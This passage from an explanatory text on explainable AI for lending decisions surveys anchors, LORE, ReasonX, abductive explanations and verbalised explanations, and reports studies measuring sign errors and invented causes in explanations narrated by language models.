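The first round has six candidate rules. Testing them all equally often would waste queries on hopeless ones, so Ribeiro and colleagues treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the slot machine that pays best in as few pulls as possible. Here each rule is a machine, each pull is one query to the model, and a pull counts as a win if the model refuses the altered application.

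The bandit algorithm, KL-LUCB, keeps a confidence interval around each rule's estimated precision. At every step, it samples the two rules whose order matters most: the current top-two rule with the lowest lower bound, and the outsider with the highest upper bound. It stops when the outsider's upper bound is at most ε above the other rule's lower bound. With ε at 0.1, the first round might go like this:

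| Candidate condition | Queries | Refusals | Estimated precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio above 40% | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Credit score below 660 | 150 | 75 | 50% |
| Two or more late payments | 150 | 60 | 40% |
| Under a year in the job | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| Loan of $10,000 to $20,000 | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Income of $40,000 to $50,000 | 20 | 4 | 20% |

Of the 420 queries, 300 went to the credit score and the late payments, because these two were competing for the second place. The interval for the score now starts at 40% and the interval for late payments ends at 50%, which is within the tolerance. (These counts use a simplified confidence bound. The real algorithm uses a stricter one and needs more queries.)

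Neither remaining rule is close to 90% precision, so the program adds a second condition to each, which gives nine different pairs. The best pair combines the conditions on ratio and score. After 100 queries and 95 refusals, its estimated precision is 95%, but the lower bound is about 88%, so the program keeps sampling. After 180 queries and 171 refusals, the lower bound passes 90%, and the rule is now an anchor. It applies to 12% of unaltered applications.

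Keeping several rules per round is called beam search. A search that kept only one could never undo a bad first choice, and it would return the first anchor it found, whereas beam search looks for the anchor with the highest coverage. In this example, the search can stop early because adding conditions can only reduce coverage. The other rule kept in the second round, ratio with late payments, covers just 7% of applications, so no rule built from it can exceed 12%. Ribeiro and colleagues kept ten rules per round, and their searches took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

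If the bank had set the threshold τ at 95%, the program could not have confirmed Dana's rule with any number of queries, because the rule's precision is exactly 95%. It would have had to add a condition, such as her late payments. That might have raised precision to 99% but cut coverage to 4%, so the explanation would have applied to a third as many people.

### How well anchors predict the model, and where they fail

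Anchors can expose unexpected behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a system that answers questions about photographs. When asked what animal was featured in a picture of a dog, the system answered "dog", and the anchor was the word "What". It also answered "dog" when asked what floor was featured in the picture. In a model that predicted rearrest after prison, one anchor for a predicted rearrest included being male and black, which led Ribeiro and colleagues to call the model unfair for bail decisions.

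They also measured how well a simulated user could forecast a model's predictions on new cases after seeing one explanation. A simulated user given an anchor made a forecast only when the rule applied, while a naive one given LIME's feature weights applied them to every case. The table gives results for three of the nine combinations of data and model from these 2018 experiments. The adult data are census records, and the model predicts whether a person earns over $50,000.

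| Data and model | Precision with anchors | Precision with naive LIME | Coverage of anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 95.6% | 81.0% | 10.7% |
| Rearrest, neural network | 93.4% | 65.7% | 1.1% |
| Lending Club, boosted trees | 99.3% | 79.9% | 28.4% |

This comparison favours anchors, since a user who abstains on nine cases in ten should be right more often than one who always answers. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added a LIME user who answered only when the weights gave a confident forecast, and tuned the cut-off to match the anchors' precision. This user covered more cases than the anchor user in five of the nine combinations (for example, 21.6% of cases on the adult data with logistic regression). But a real user could not find the right cut-off, because it varied between 67% and 91% and the tuning used the test answers. So the advantage of anchors is mostly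 that people can tell when to use them, as a small study with students also suggested.

Low coverage is less of a problem when people see several anchors. For boosted trees on the rearrest data, one anchor covered 4.8% of cases on average, but ten anchors chosen to overlap as little as possible covered about half.

Anchors fail when a case lies near the model's decision boundary. One man in the adult data had a predicted probability of 57% of earning over $50,000, so almost any change to his record reversed the prediction. His anchor set conditions on nine of the twelve features in his record (country, capital losses, race, relationship, marriage, age, sex, education and occupation), so it nearly restated the record. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that LIME's weights may be more useful in such cases. Dana's estimated risk of 42% is well above the bank's 25% cut-off, which helps keep her rule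 short. An applicant at 26% would get a long rule that applies to almost nobody else, although that applicant may need only a small change to be approved and has the most use for a good explanation.

### Rules that come with a way out

An anchor gives conditions that were enough for a refusal, but Dana may care more about what would get her approved. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) introduced LORE, which fits one small decision tree around the case and uses it to explain both why she was refused and what would get her approved.

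LORE first needs training data near the point where the prediction changes. It makes many copies of Dana's application and breeds them for ten generations with a genetic algorithm, which swaps values between copies, replaces some at random and keeps the copies with the highest fitness. The fitness of a copy z of the case x is

1 if the model gives z the wanted prediction, plus (1 − d(x, z)), minus 1 if z is identical to x,

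where d is a distance between 0 and 1. One run breeds refusals and another breeds approvals, so both kinds end up close to Dana. LORE then fits a decision tree to about 1,000 of these cases, labelled with the model's predictions.

Dana's path through this tree is the rule. To find the changes that would flip the prediction, LORE takes every path that ends in approval and counts the conditions Dana fails. Suppose there are three such paths. One requires a ratio of at most 38%, another a score of at least 670, and the third a ratio of at most 45% together with three years in the job and no late payments. Dana fails one condition on each of the first two paths and two on the third, so LORE returns the first two, which she can meet by paying off some debt or raising her score.

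The advice is reliable only if the tree matches the model. Guidotti and colleagues report fidelity of about 99% on two of their datasets, COMPAS and German credit, but they measured it on the same generated cases that they used to train the trees. Agreement on the case being explained is more informative, and it was lower, at 94.2% for COMPAS and 92.5% for German credit. In the remaining cases, the rule explained a decision that the model had not made. A program can detect this with one query and should then withhold the explanation. The trees were small, with an average depth of about 5 on COMPAS. A single tree for all the cases had a depth of 12 and matched the model less well.

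LORE also suggests some changes that people cannot make. In one COMPAS example, the rule for a high-risk score included being African-American and at most 39 years old, and the suggested changes were to be over 40 or to be Native American. The example reveals a good deal about the score, but Guidotti and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can lower their age or change their race, and that ruling out such suggestions requires extra knowledge about the features.

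ReasonX (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) lets users supply that knowledge. It works on a decision tree, which may be the bank's actual model or a surrogate for it. ReasonX turns each path through the tree into a set of linear inequalities, the user adds more, and a constraint solver looks for applications that satisfy both a path's inequalities and the user's. Dana could hold her income and late payments fixed, allow her credit score to rise by at most 20 points, and ask for the nearest application that the tree approves. If ReasonX returns no answer, no change within those limits would alter the tree's decision. If she hasn't decided how much to borrow, she can also enter a range for the loan amount and find out which amounts lead to approval.

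The constraints can also span two models. State and colleagues trained one tree on each half of the adult data to simulate retraining a model over time. For one person, the first tree required a capital gain above $5,095.50 to predict a high income, and the second required more than $5,119. The second tree would not have predicted a high income for someone who followed the first explanation and ended up between the two figures. ReasonX found the changes that worked under both trees. A bank that updates its model every year could use this to avoid giving advice that stops working after an update.

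### Coverage, length and speed

State and colleagues compared ReasonX with anchors on 100 cases from the Adult dataset. ReasonX's rules came from a surrogate tree for the whole model. The rows below show results for a minimum precision, or confidence, of 95%.

| Method | Cases with an answer | Conditions per rule | Precision | Coverage | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 100% | 2.66 | 93.0% | 17.4% | 0.303 |
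| ReasonX, tree of depth 3 | 70% | 2.97 | 97.9% | 69.4% | 0.009 |
| ReasonX, tree of depth 5 | 76% | 4.00 | 98.8% | 60.2% | 0.010 |

ReasonX looks better on precision, coverage and speed, but it gave no rule for the harder cases, about a quarter of people or more, where the surrogate's prediction was wrong or not confident enough. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves, so the people who did get a rule were mostly in large leaves. When State and colleagues raised the required confidence, the coverage of ReasonX's rules went up, because only the largest and clearest leaves remained. The times exclude set-up. Anchors had an average precision of 93%, slightly below the 95% the user had asked for.

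The right method for the bank depends on how many explanations it needs. A surrogate tree takes little computation per case, which suits a bank that has to explain thousands of refusals, but the bank needs a fallback for applicants whose refusals the tree can't explain. An anchor takes longer to compute and applies to fewer cases, but every applicant gets one. LORE's rules are about as short as anchors. They averaged 2.2 conditions on the German credit data, and a separate study found the same average for anchors on a different model.

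The anchor search is much slower on long inputs because the number of possible conditions grows with the input. *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* (Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa, 2025) addresses this for recordings such as heart traces, where every time step is a feature. The method keeps the time steps with the largest LIME or SHAP weights and finds a range for each within which the prediction stays the same. These ranges form the rule. Mozolewski et al. report rules of similar quality to anchors, with better coverage and less computation on long recordings.

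### What certainty costs

An abductive explanation guarantees the prediction, while an anchor only nearly guarantees it. A solver can find an abductive explanation if it has a complete description of the model. In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) did this for boosted trees, the kind of model the bank uses. They wrote each path of each tree as a constraint that fixes the path's contribution to the score, added up the contributions, and used the solver to search for an input that satisfies an anchor but gets a different prediction. A single call to the solver either finds such a counterexample or proves that none exists.

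Their small example is a model that sorts animals into classes. For a pit viper, the anchor was "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins" and the prediction was "reptile". But a toad in the same dataset also meets all four conditions, and the model classified it as an amphibian. To repair the rule, their program starts with the viper's full description and removes unneeded features, using the solver to check each removal. It tries removing features outside the anchor first, to keep the result close to the original. The repaired rule had six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail.

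They then checked an anchor for every distinct case in five datasets.

| Dataset | Anchors with a counterexample | Conditions per anchor | Conditions after correction | Seconds to find the anchor | Seconds to repair it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Adult | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| COMPAS | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Rearrest | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
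| German credit | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 | 0.39 | 8.26 |

The high percentages show that "these conditions were sufficient" is usually false if taken literally, but they don't mean that anchors are usually wrong. A rule fails if it has a single counterexample anywhere in the feature space, even if the solver had to construct a person who could never exist. A rule with 99.9% precision therefore fails just as one with 60% does, though anchors are only meant to have high precision. Dana's anchor would fail too, because it has six exceptions.

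LIME did no better overall. When Ignatiev and colleagues treated its top features as a rule, between 24% and 94% of the rules had counterexamples. That share was smaller than for anchors on four of the five datasets, but they had set LIME to pick as many features as an exact explanation contained, and exact explanations were longer than the anchors.

On the Lending Club data, guaranteeing a rule's prediction took few extra conditions, because the credit score alone often determines the prediction. On the German credit data, it increased the average rule from 2.2 conditions to 9.0. The solver could sometimes find a shorter exact rule, with 6.3 conditions on average, but that took about a minute per case. Every added condition also reduces the number of people the rule applies to. Only someone with access to the model's trees can use the solver, whereas the anchor method requires only the model's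 predictions.

Neural networks require even more computation, and recent work keeps it manageable by proving narrower claims. In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) consider a network that reads road signs. Mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign would be far worse than most other errors, so they analyse only that error. Their method ranks the pixels by how strongly they push the network towards "60", then finds the largest group of top-ranked pixels that can all change by up to a small amount ε without making "60" the preferred answer. The proof doesn't cover larger changes or changes to other pixels.

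### Anchors that contradict each other

Anchors can conflict, like the rules in a rule set. A second anchor, found for another applicant, might predict approval for anyone with an income above $100,000 and over five years in the job, and some of these people may also have Dana's debt ratio and a low score. Ribeiro and colleagues thought such conflicts unlikely because both anchors have high precision. They suggested warning the user if one occurred and perhaps raising τ.

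High precision limits how many applicants can match two rules with opposite predictions. Dana's rule covers 120 of the 1,000 applications and has 6 exceptions. If the approval rule covers 200 and has 10 exceptions, at most 16 applicants can match both, because the model makes only one prediction for each applicant, so anyone who matches both must be an exception to one of the rules. Still, a bank that has sent out hundreds of explanations has many pairs of rules that could conflict.

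Siala and colleagues measured how often anchors conflict. They repeated the original experiments with four types of model on three datasets and generated anchors for all the validation cases. They then used a solver to check, for every pair of anchors with opposite predictions, whether some possible input would satisfy both. The share of pairs that conflicted ranged from 0.25%, for a random forest on the rearrest data, to 9.38%, for logistic regression on the Lending Club data. For boosted trees, it was 0.31% on the rearrest data, 2.47% on Lending Club and 4.03% on the adult data. The last figure, though low, represents 3,195 conflicting pairs among 565 anchors.

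Logistic regression had the highest share on all three datasets, and more accurate models tended to have fewer conflicts. Siala and colleagues take this as a sign that the quality of anchors depends on the quality of the model, but three datasets are too few to establish that. As with rule sets, the percentages don't show how many real people would receive contradictory forecasts. Abductive explanations cannot conflict, because no input can satisfy two rules that guarantee different predictions.

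### What an anchor rules out

Dana's neighbour has a debt ratio of 45% and a score of 630, and will probably expect a refusal after reading Dana's anchor. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that most anchors do not logically support any conclusion of this kind.

Their definition compares what a person can exclude before and after receiving the explanation. Let F be the set of models the person considers possible, F_predict the models in F that give Dana the prediction she received, and F_explain the models in F_predict for which the explanation is also true. For n other applicants drawn at random, each set of models allows certain patterns of predictions. The explanation is informative if, for large enough n, there is a positive probability that F_explain allows fewer patterns than F_predict. If both sets always allow the same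 patterns, the explanation doesn't help the person exclude any predictions for the other applicants.

For an anchor that comes with its exact precision p, they prove three results about decision trees:

- If the tree may be arbitrarily deep and p is strictly between 0 and 1, the anchor is uninformative for every n.
- If the tree's depth is at most some known number K, the anchor is informative.
- If p is exactly 1, the anchor is informative even for trees of unlimited depth.

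The first result is counterintuitive because the model refuses 95% of the people who meet Dana's rule. But if 120 of any given 1,000 applicants meet the rule, a deep enough tree can put each of the 120 in a tiny box of their own and predict approval there. The theorem assumes continuous features, so the boxes can be small enough to contain a negligible share of the population. In the rest of the region, the tree can refuse or approve people in whatever proportion brings the overall precision to exactly 95%. The anchor's stated precision is then correct for this tree, even though the anchor wrongly predicts refusal for all 120 applicants.

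This trick doesn't work with a tree of limited depth. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves, and once the sampled applicants occupy all of them, none are left for adjusting the precision. The trick also fails when precision is perfect, because the whole region then has one prediction and no applicant inside it can have a box with a different one.

The theorem is about certainty, so it doesn't contradict the high precision of the simulated users. By the definition of precision, the model has a 95% chance of refusing a person picked at random from those who meet Dana's rule. A clerk who forecasts many randomly chosen cases will therefore do well. Günther and colleagues leave this kind of probabilistic conclusion to future work. But the neighbour wasn't picked at random. If the exceptions are mostly people under 25 and the neighbour is 23, the 95% figure is misleading, and the anchor doesn't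 show this.

The first result still holds for any finite number of anchors that don't overlap, so collecting more of them doesn't help in the sense of the theorem. Ten anchors that together cover half of all cases, as in the rearrest data, can make someone a much better forecaster on average without settling the prediction for a single new person. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP's weights are also uninformative for trees of unlimited depth, and so is a changed application that would get approved, unless it is the closest one possible.

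They recommend giving people extra information with the explanation, such as a limit on the model's complexity. This could work well for a small tree but would achieve little for the bank's model. If each of its 400 trees is three tests deep, a single tree that makes the same predictions might need a depth of up to 1,200. The argument for limited depth would then require a sample large enough to use up as many as 2^1,200 leaves, so nobody could draw a conclusion from the limit.

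Perfect precision is the more practical option, but sampling can't establish it. Even if the model refuses all 1,000 altered applications in a sample, the rule's true precision could still be 99.8%. Only a solver can prove that there are no exceptions, but the resulting rules are longer and take more time to find, as the German credit data illustrate. The rule must also use ranges, such as a ratio above 40%, because a rule that fixes Dana's exact ratio would cover almost nobody.

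Günther and colleagues consider uninformative explanations acceptable for exploring data or debugging code, but object to them where people need to rely on what they infer. A developer who draws a wrong conclusion from an anchor can discover the mistake by running the model on a few more cases, but Dana's neighbour would have to apply for a loan to discover it.

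## Sentences written from a model's numbers

Dana can do little with an anchor, a path through a tree or a table of weights until someone turns it into sentences. A verbalised explanation is text written from one of these outputs. The program that writes it chooses what to mention, in what order and in what words, and each choice can mislead her even if the numbers are right.

### Filling in a template

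The simplest method is to fill in the gaps in a template. The bank might mention every feature that raised an applicant's estimated risk by at least five points, largest first, and then the one that lowered it most. Dana would read: "We estimate your risk of default at 42%, and our limit is 25%. Compared with our average applicant, your debt-to-income ratio (43%), credit score (640) and late payments (2) raised your risk. Your income ($48,000) lowered it." The letter would omit her time in the job and the loan amount because they fall below the cut-off. The same weights always produce the same words, so the bank can check every phrase before sending any letters.

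The five-point cut-off is arbitrary. Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2024) select features in a more principled way in *Generating Simple, Conservative and Unifying Explanations for Logistic Regression Models*. Logistic regression adds up a fixed number of points for each feature value and converts the total into a probability. In their example, the model predicts that a car is acceptable if its total is above zero. One car gets 1.48 points for seating four, 0.94 for medium safety, 0.43 for a big boot and 0.19 for having four doors. Its high price (−0.45), its high maintenance costs (−0.29) and the model's starting value (−1.67) total −2.41. The program adds up the positive values, largest first, until they outweigh the negative ones. Seating and safety add up to 2.42, which is just enough, so the sentence gives these two as the main reasons.

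For Dana, the same procedure would start from the average of 16%, subtract 3 points for her income and add 12 for her debt ratio. That makes 25%, which is not above the limit, so the program would also add her credit score. "Enough" means less here than it does for the car, because the effect of the debt ratio in the bank's 400 trees may depend on the credit score, whereas a feature's points in a logistic regression don't depend on the other features.

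### Reason statements from lenders

US lenders have to send refused applicants something similar under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender must notify an applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and if it refuses credit, it must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to meet internal standards or reach a qualifying score isn't enough. According to the official commentary, the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered, even if the applicant can't see how they relate to creditworthiness, and giving more than four is unlikely to help.

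A lender can rank the features by weight and look up a standard phrase for each, using Regulation B's sample form for some of them. Dana's debt ratio would become "Excessive obligations in relation to income", her late payments "Delinquent past or present credit obligations with others", and her eight months in the job "Length of employment". The form has no phrase for her credit score, but the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a lender that relied on such a score to disclose it along with the main factors that lowered it. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her.

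The ranking depends on whom the bank compares her with. The commentary prescribes no method but describes two for scoring systems. The bank can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. Suppose applicants who narrowly got a loan had average weights of +8 for debt ratio, +1 for credit score, −1 for late payments and zero for everything else.

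| Feature | Dana compared with all applicants | Dana compared with those who narrowly passed |
|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio | +12 | +4 |
| Credit score | +9 | +8 |
| Late payments | +5 | +6 |

Her debt ratio is the first reason in one letter and the third in the other. Both letters are correct, but what she tries to change first would probably depend on which one she read.

European law requires more than a list of factors. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions, and the EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually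 applied to the personal data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet that standard. Telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, and LORE and ReasonX produce this kind of statement. A company that invokes trade secrets must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests.

The EU's AI Act, which classes credit scoring as high-risk, adds a separate right. Under Article 86, people affected by certain decisions based on a high-risk system can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this article was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it covers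 only systems the Act classes as high-risk, so a postponement could delay it in practice.

### Text that addresses a reader's surprise

Dana may understand the reasons in her letter and still be puzzled, because she had expected her income to be enough. Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of Context on Users' Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions*, wrote a program that looks for such expectations in the data and responds to them. It explains decision trees, so suppose the bank uses the small tree from the discussion of rule-based models. Suppose also that the bank refused 15% of past applicants with an income like Dana's, against 20% of all applicants. Anyone who knew these figures would expect an approval, but the tree refuses her and never tests income. The program would write something like this:

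"Income makes no difference here, although one might expect from the data that applicants with your income would be much more likely to get a loan than a refusal (85% against 15%). The system refuses everyone with two or more late payments, a loan of $20,000 or less, a ratio above 40% and a score below 660."

The phrase "a great deal more likely" comes from earlier research on the words people choose for differences in probability. The second half of the text is the basic explanation, which just follows the path through the tree and so includes the redundant loan condition.

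The program compares how common an outcome is among people with a given feature value to how common it is overall. It looks for four kinds of conflict between the expectation this comparison creates and the prediction. In the experiment, 83 people played either the director of a childcare centre that used a decision tree to choose which children to admit, or a sales representative at a telecom company that used one to predict which customers would leave. They saw the relevant percentages, guessed the outcome, and compared the longer explanation with the basic one. The table shows how many responses favoured each, leaving out those that favoured both or neither.

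| Surprise addressed | Childcare: longer / basic | Telecom: longer / basic |
|---|---|---|
| The predicted outcome seemed unlikely | 33 / 12 | 46 / 21 |
| Another outcome seemed likeliest | 33 / 13 | 23 / 6 |
| Another outcome seemed likeliest, and the feature behind that expectation had no effect (Dana's case) | 38 / 14 | 34 / 31 |
| The outcome was as expected, but the feature had no effect | 8 / 6 | 14 / 20 |

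The extra text helped most when people had guessed wrong. In the childcare study, these people rated their understanding of the system's reasoning 3.61 out of 5 with the longer explanation and 2.66 with the basic one. Among those who had guessed right, the gap was smaller (3.61 against 3.20), and they found more irrelevant or misleading material in the longer version. In the telecom study, people preferred the longer version only when the prediction contradicted their guess. The longer explanations averaged 60 words and the basic ones 29, so length may account for part of the preference, though it can't explain the last row of the table. The participants' expectations came from percentages they had just read, whereas a real applicant would bring her own expectations, which the program can't access.

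The 2024 study on cars tested two ways of extending a simple explanation. One version mentioned the high price but added that the car would be unacceptable if it seated only two. The other stated that the system accepts 85 out of 100 cars with the same seating and safety rating, which is the precision of a rule with those two conditions. Forty people rated how much they liked each explanation from 1 to 7. Both extended versions scored about 5.2, and the simple one 3.4. This time, the extra text was not more valuable when people had guessed the prediction wrong. They still liked the extended versions better, but differences in completeness and understanding were no longer significant. Only 16% of responses involved a wrong guess, so the study could easily have missed an effect.

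People also wanted to read about features that had hardly affected the prediction. When an explanation left out the car's price, at least 75% of participants said they had expected to see it, and they liked explanations less when an expected feature was missing. A bank that wants satisfied readers therefore has a reason to mention income even when it had no influence, and can do so honestly by saying that income made no difference.

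### Language models as narrators

A language model can turn the same weights into sentences without using prewritten phrases. The prompt usually contains a description of the prediction task, the person's features, the largest weights and instructions on length and style. In *Explingo*, Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o a list of features with their values and SHAP weights. It wrote, for example, that 2,090 square feet of living space raised a house's predicted price by about $16,400.

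Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, went beyond summaries by asking GPT-4 for a plausible, fluent story about why a model could have made its prediction. Lay readers found these stories convincing 93% of the time. But in the paper's example of a refused loan, the story describes the applicant as living in "their own house", while the table above it lists him as renting. Several data scientists in the survey objected that the stories went beyond the facts.

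With a prompt of this kind, Dana might receive the following:

"We declined your application because your debt-to-income ratio of 43% leaves you too little money for another monthly payment. Your credit score of 640 and two late payments suggest that you have trouble managing your bills, and your modest income added to the risk. For these reasons, you would not be able to repay the loan."

It reads well, and all its numbers are correct. But her income lowered the estimate, and nothing in the weights supports the remark about managing bills.

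Errors in sign, such as the one about income, are the best studied. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models explain unfavourable predictions, including 100 credit refusals based on German data from the 1970s. Each explanation had to cover the three features with the largest SHAP weights. The table shows how often the models correctly stated a feature's value, the direction of its effect and its rank in the credit refusals.

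| Narrator | Value | Direction | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 92.7% | 93.0% |
| Mistral Large | 90.0% | 81.0% | 72.3% |
| Ministral 14B | 91.7% | 67.8% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96.1% | 60.5% | 74.0% |

The two most expensive models were the most accurate. Each letter covers three features, so at 98% accuracy a bank would send about six wrong directions in every 100 letters. With GPT-4o mini, it would send more than one wrong direction per letter on average.

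Across the four datasets, 86% of these errors in direction presented a favourable feature as a reason for the unfavourable decision. In the credit data, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favour, and so did a credit history labelled "critical". GPT-4o mini never described such features correctly. When all three top features were favourable, some narrators invented a problem. One mentioned past challenges to a student who had never failed a class.

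An earlier experiment points to the same cause. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, reversed the signs in SHAP tables before giving them to four language models, so that, for example, scoring goals lowered a football team's chance of an award. The models restored between 15% and 31% of the original signs. With unaltered tables, they got only about 1% to 4% of the signs wrong. Evidently, a language model can write the more plausible direction instead of the one in the table. Readers most need an accurate explanation when the predictive model has learned something odd. A language model that changed "asthma lowers the predicted risk" to "asthma raises it" would have hidden the problem in the pneumonia model.

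Such errors can also affect some groups more than others. In data on employees, one to five years of work experience was favourable, but GPT-4o mini described it as unfavourable in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had that much experience, so GPT-4o mini gave the right direction for the most important feature for 37% of women and 70% of men. Hiding people's sex from the narrator doesn't fix this error, because the feature value triggers it. Giving the narrator a sensitive attribute can cause a different problem. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given the race of rejected law school applicants, it assured 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white applicants that characteristics such as race had played no part. Under a 250-word limit, these assurances displaced information about the applicant's other features.

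### Which errors a program can catch

The letter to Dana contains four kinds of error, and a program that has only her data and the weights can't catch all of them.

| Error | In Dana's letter | Can a program check it against the source? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sign, size or order | Income "added to the risk" | Yes |
| Dropped uncertainty | She "would not be able to repay" | Only if the source states the uncertainty |
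| Invented cause | "Trouble managing your bills" | It can flag facts missing from the source, but can't tell whether they are true |
| Weight told as a causal story | The ratio "leaves you too little money" | No |

To check signs and ranks, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues have a second language model extract each feature's rank, sign and value from the text. Ordinary code then compares these with the SHAP table. In a test, the method flagged all 60 texts with deliberate errors and wrongly flagged one of 53 correct texts. The researchers themselves got about 3% of the signs wrong in narratives they wrote by hand.

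*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) uses this check to correct texts automatically. If the code finds a mismatch, it returns the text to the narrator with a note such as "this feature has the wrong sign", and the narrator rewrites it. He and Martens began with 100 texts from the worst of four runs by an older model. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both narrator and reader, the number of texts with errors fell from 30 to 6 after one rewrite and 3 after two. Adding a language model that also improved the flow of the text made the ranks less accurate on four of the five datasets. The same checker guided the rewrites and counted the remaining errors, so the counts would miss any mistake that it consistently misread. The checker also flagged some correct texts, and having five language models vote on what a text stated reduced this for most models.

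Asking a language model to grade the whole text is less reliable. The grader in *Explingo*, also GPT-4o, agreed with human labels on 96% of 50 texts, but Zytek and colleagues had tuned its prompt on those same texts. On one dataset, it scored every text as inaccurate, possibly because the texts described a file as "larger" and the grader had no information about typical file sizes. On another, it rejected a correct sentence about poisonous mushrooms. In one of the paper's main results, five handwritten style examples made the narrator's sentences more concise but lowered measured accuracy from 100% to 78%. Grading errors caused some of that drop.

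Uncertainty is harder to check because the narrator's input leaves out much of it. A 42% risk means that, if the estimate is right, 58 of 100 such applicants would repay. A program can make sure that the letter states this probability, and in Van den Bulck and colleagues' tests all the narrators except the smallest reported it correctly every time. But different weighting methods often disagree, so the weights may be unstable, and a single table doesn't show this. Templates have the same weakness. Maruf and colleagues acknowledge that their texts about cars leave out the model's accuracy.

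Invented causes and causal stories are the hardest errors to detect, partly because developers ask for them. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues' prompt asked the language model to suggest why each feature might have mattered, but a SHAP table holds no information about that. They tried measuring perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a sentence a low probability. Perplexity rose for 42 of 47 isolated claims when they made the claims unreasonable. The test failed on narratives written from reversed tables, and for some models perplexity fell. A language model that has to justify a strange weight tends to produce a believable justification, which a test for unbelievable sentences will miss.

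A claim about the bank's model is easier to test than a claim about Dana's life. If a letter says that paying off debt would lower her estimate by 12 points, the bank can't confirm this from the weights, but it can change her debt ratio and run the model again. It can't use the model to check whether her debts really leave her too little money. The bank could forbid such claims, but the texts would lose the storytelling that made readers like them.

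### Answering questions by running the model

In a second experiment in a 2023 study by Maruf and colleagues, 89 people imagined being a patient whose risk of heart disease a decision tree had predicted, and chose from six follow-up questions. "Which changes would give me a different prediction?" ranked first both among people who wanted to change the prediction and among those who only wanted to understand it.

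A dialogue system can answer such a question by running the model. In *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) use a language model only to translate the question into a small programming language. If Dana asked "What if my debt ratio were 35%?", the translation would select her application, set the ratio to 35% and request the new probability. The system would then run these commands and report the model's actual output in a sentence. The language also has commands for feature weights, for changes that flip a prediction and for common errors. When several explanation methods could answer a question, the system uses the one with the highest fidelity.

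This design prevents the language model from inventing numbers, but the model can still mistranslate the question. The best translator in the 2022 tests produced exactly the right commands for 63.5% of questions about German credit data and 76.8% of those about diabetes. For questions that needed combinations of commands absent from the training examples, these figures fell to 44.6% and 51.2%. Newer language models have scored higher, though on different questions and commands. In *Explainability Assistant* (2026), a system for models of energy use, Gemini 2.5 Flash translated 93% to 94% of questions correctly. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), too, a language model chooses the explanation method and ordinary code runs it.

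When a system mistranslates a user's question, it may correctly answer a different one. If Dana asks about applicants under 25 and the system selects those over 25, every number in the reply will match the model's output, so the checks for narrators would miss the error. TalkToModel restates the selection in its answers, for example "on data with age greater than 30", so that users can notice such mistakes.

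Users seem to like these systems. Among health workers who tried both TalkToModel and a conventional dashboard, 73% said they were more likely to use the dialogue in future, compared with 54% of machine-learning graduate students. *SimXAI* (2026) found that people also performed better on tasks when a modern language model replaced an older dialogue design. It cautions that a reply can faithfully reproduce a tool's output even when that output is incomplete or misleading. For example, if Dana asks why the bank refused her and the system uses a surrogate that doesn't match the 400 trees on her case, the reply will be fluent and will report the surrogate's output accurately, but it will give her the wrong reason for the refusal.

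## Free-text justifications written by models

A program can compare a letter written from feature weights with the weights themselves. It can't do this for Dana's free-text justification, about her new job and existing debts, because the language model that wrote it had no rules or weights from the 400 trees. The model wrote the reasons as it writes any other text, by repeatedly picking a likely next word. It learned which words are likely from text written by people who knew nothing about the bank's trees.

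### Reasons learned from bird descriptions and a video game

In early systems, one network made the prediction and another wrote an explanation of it. Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, built such a system for identifying birds in photographs. They distinguished introspection, which describes how the model reached its output ("because filter 2 has a high activation"), from justification, which describes visible evidence that fits the output ("because it has red eyes"). They chose justification because people who know nothing about computer vision can use it.

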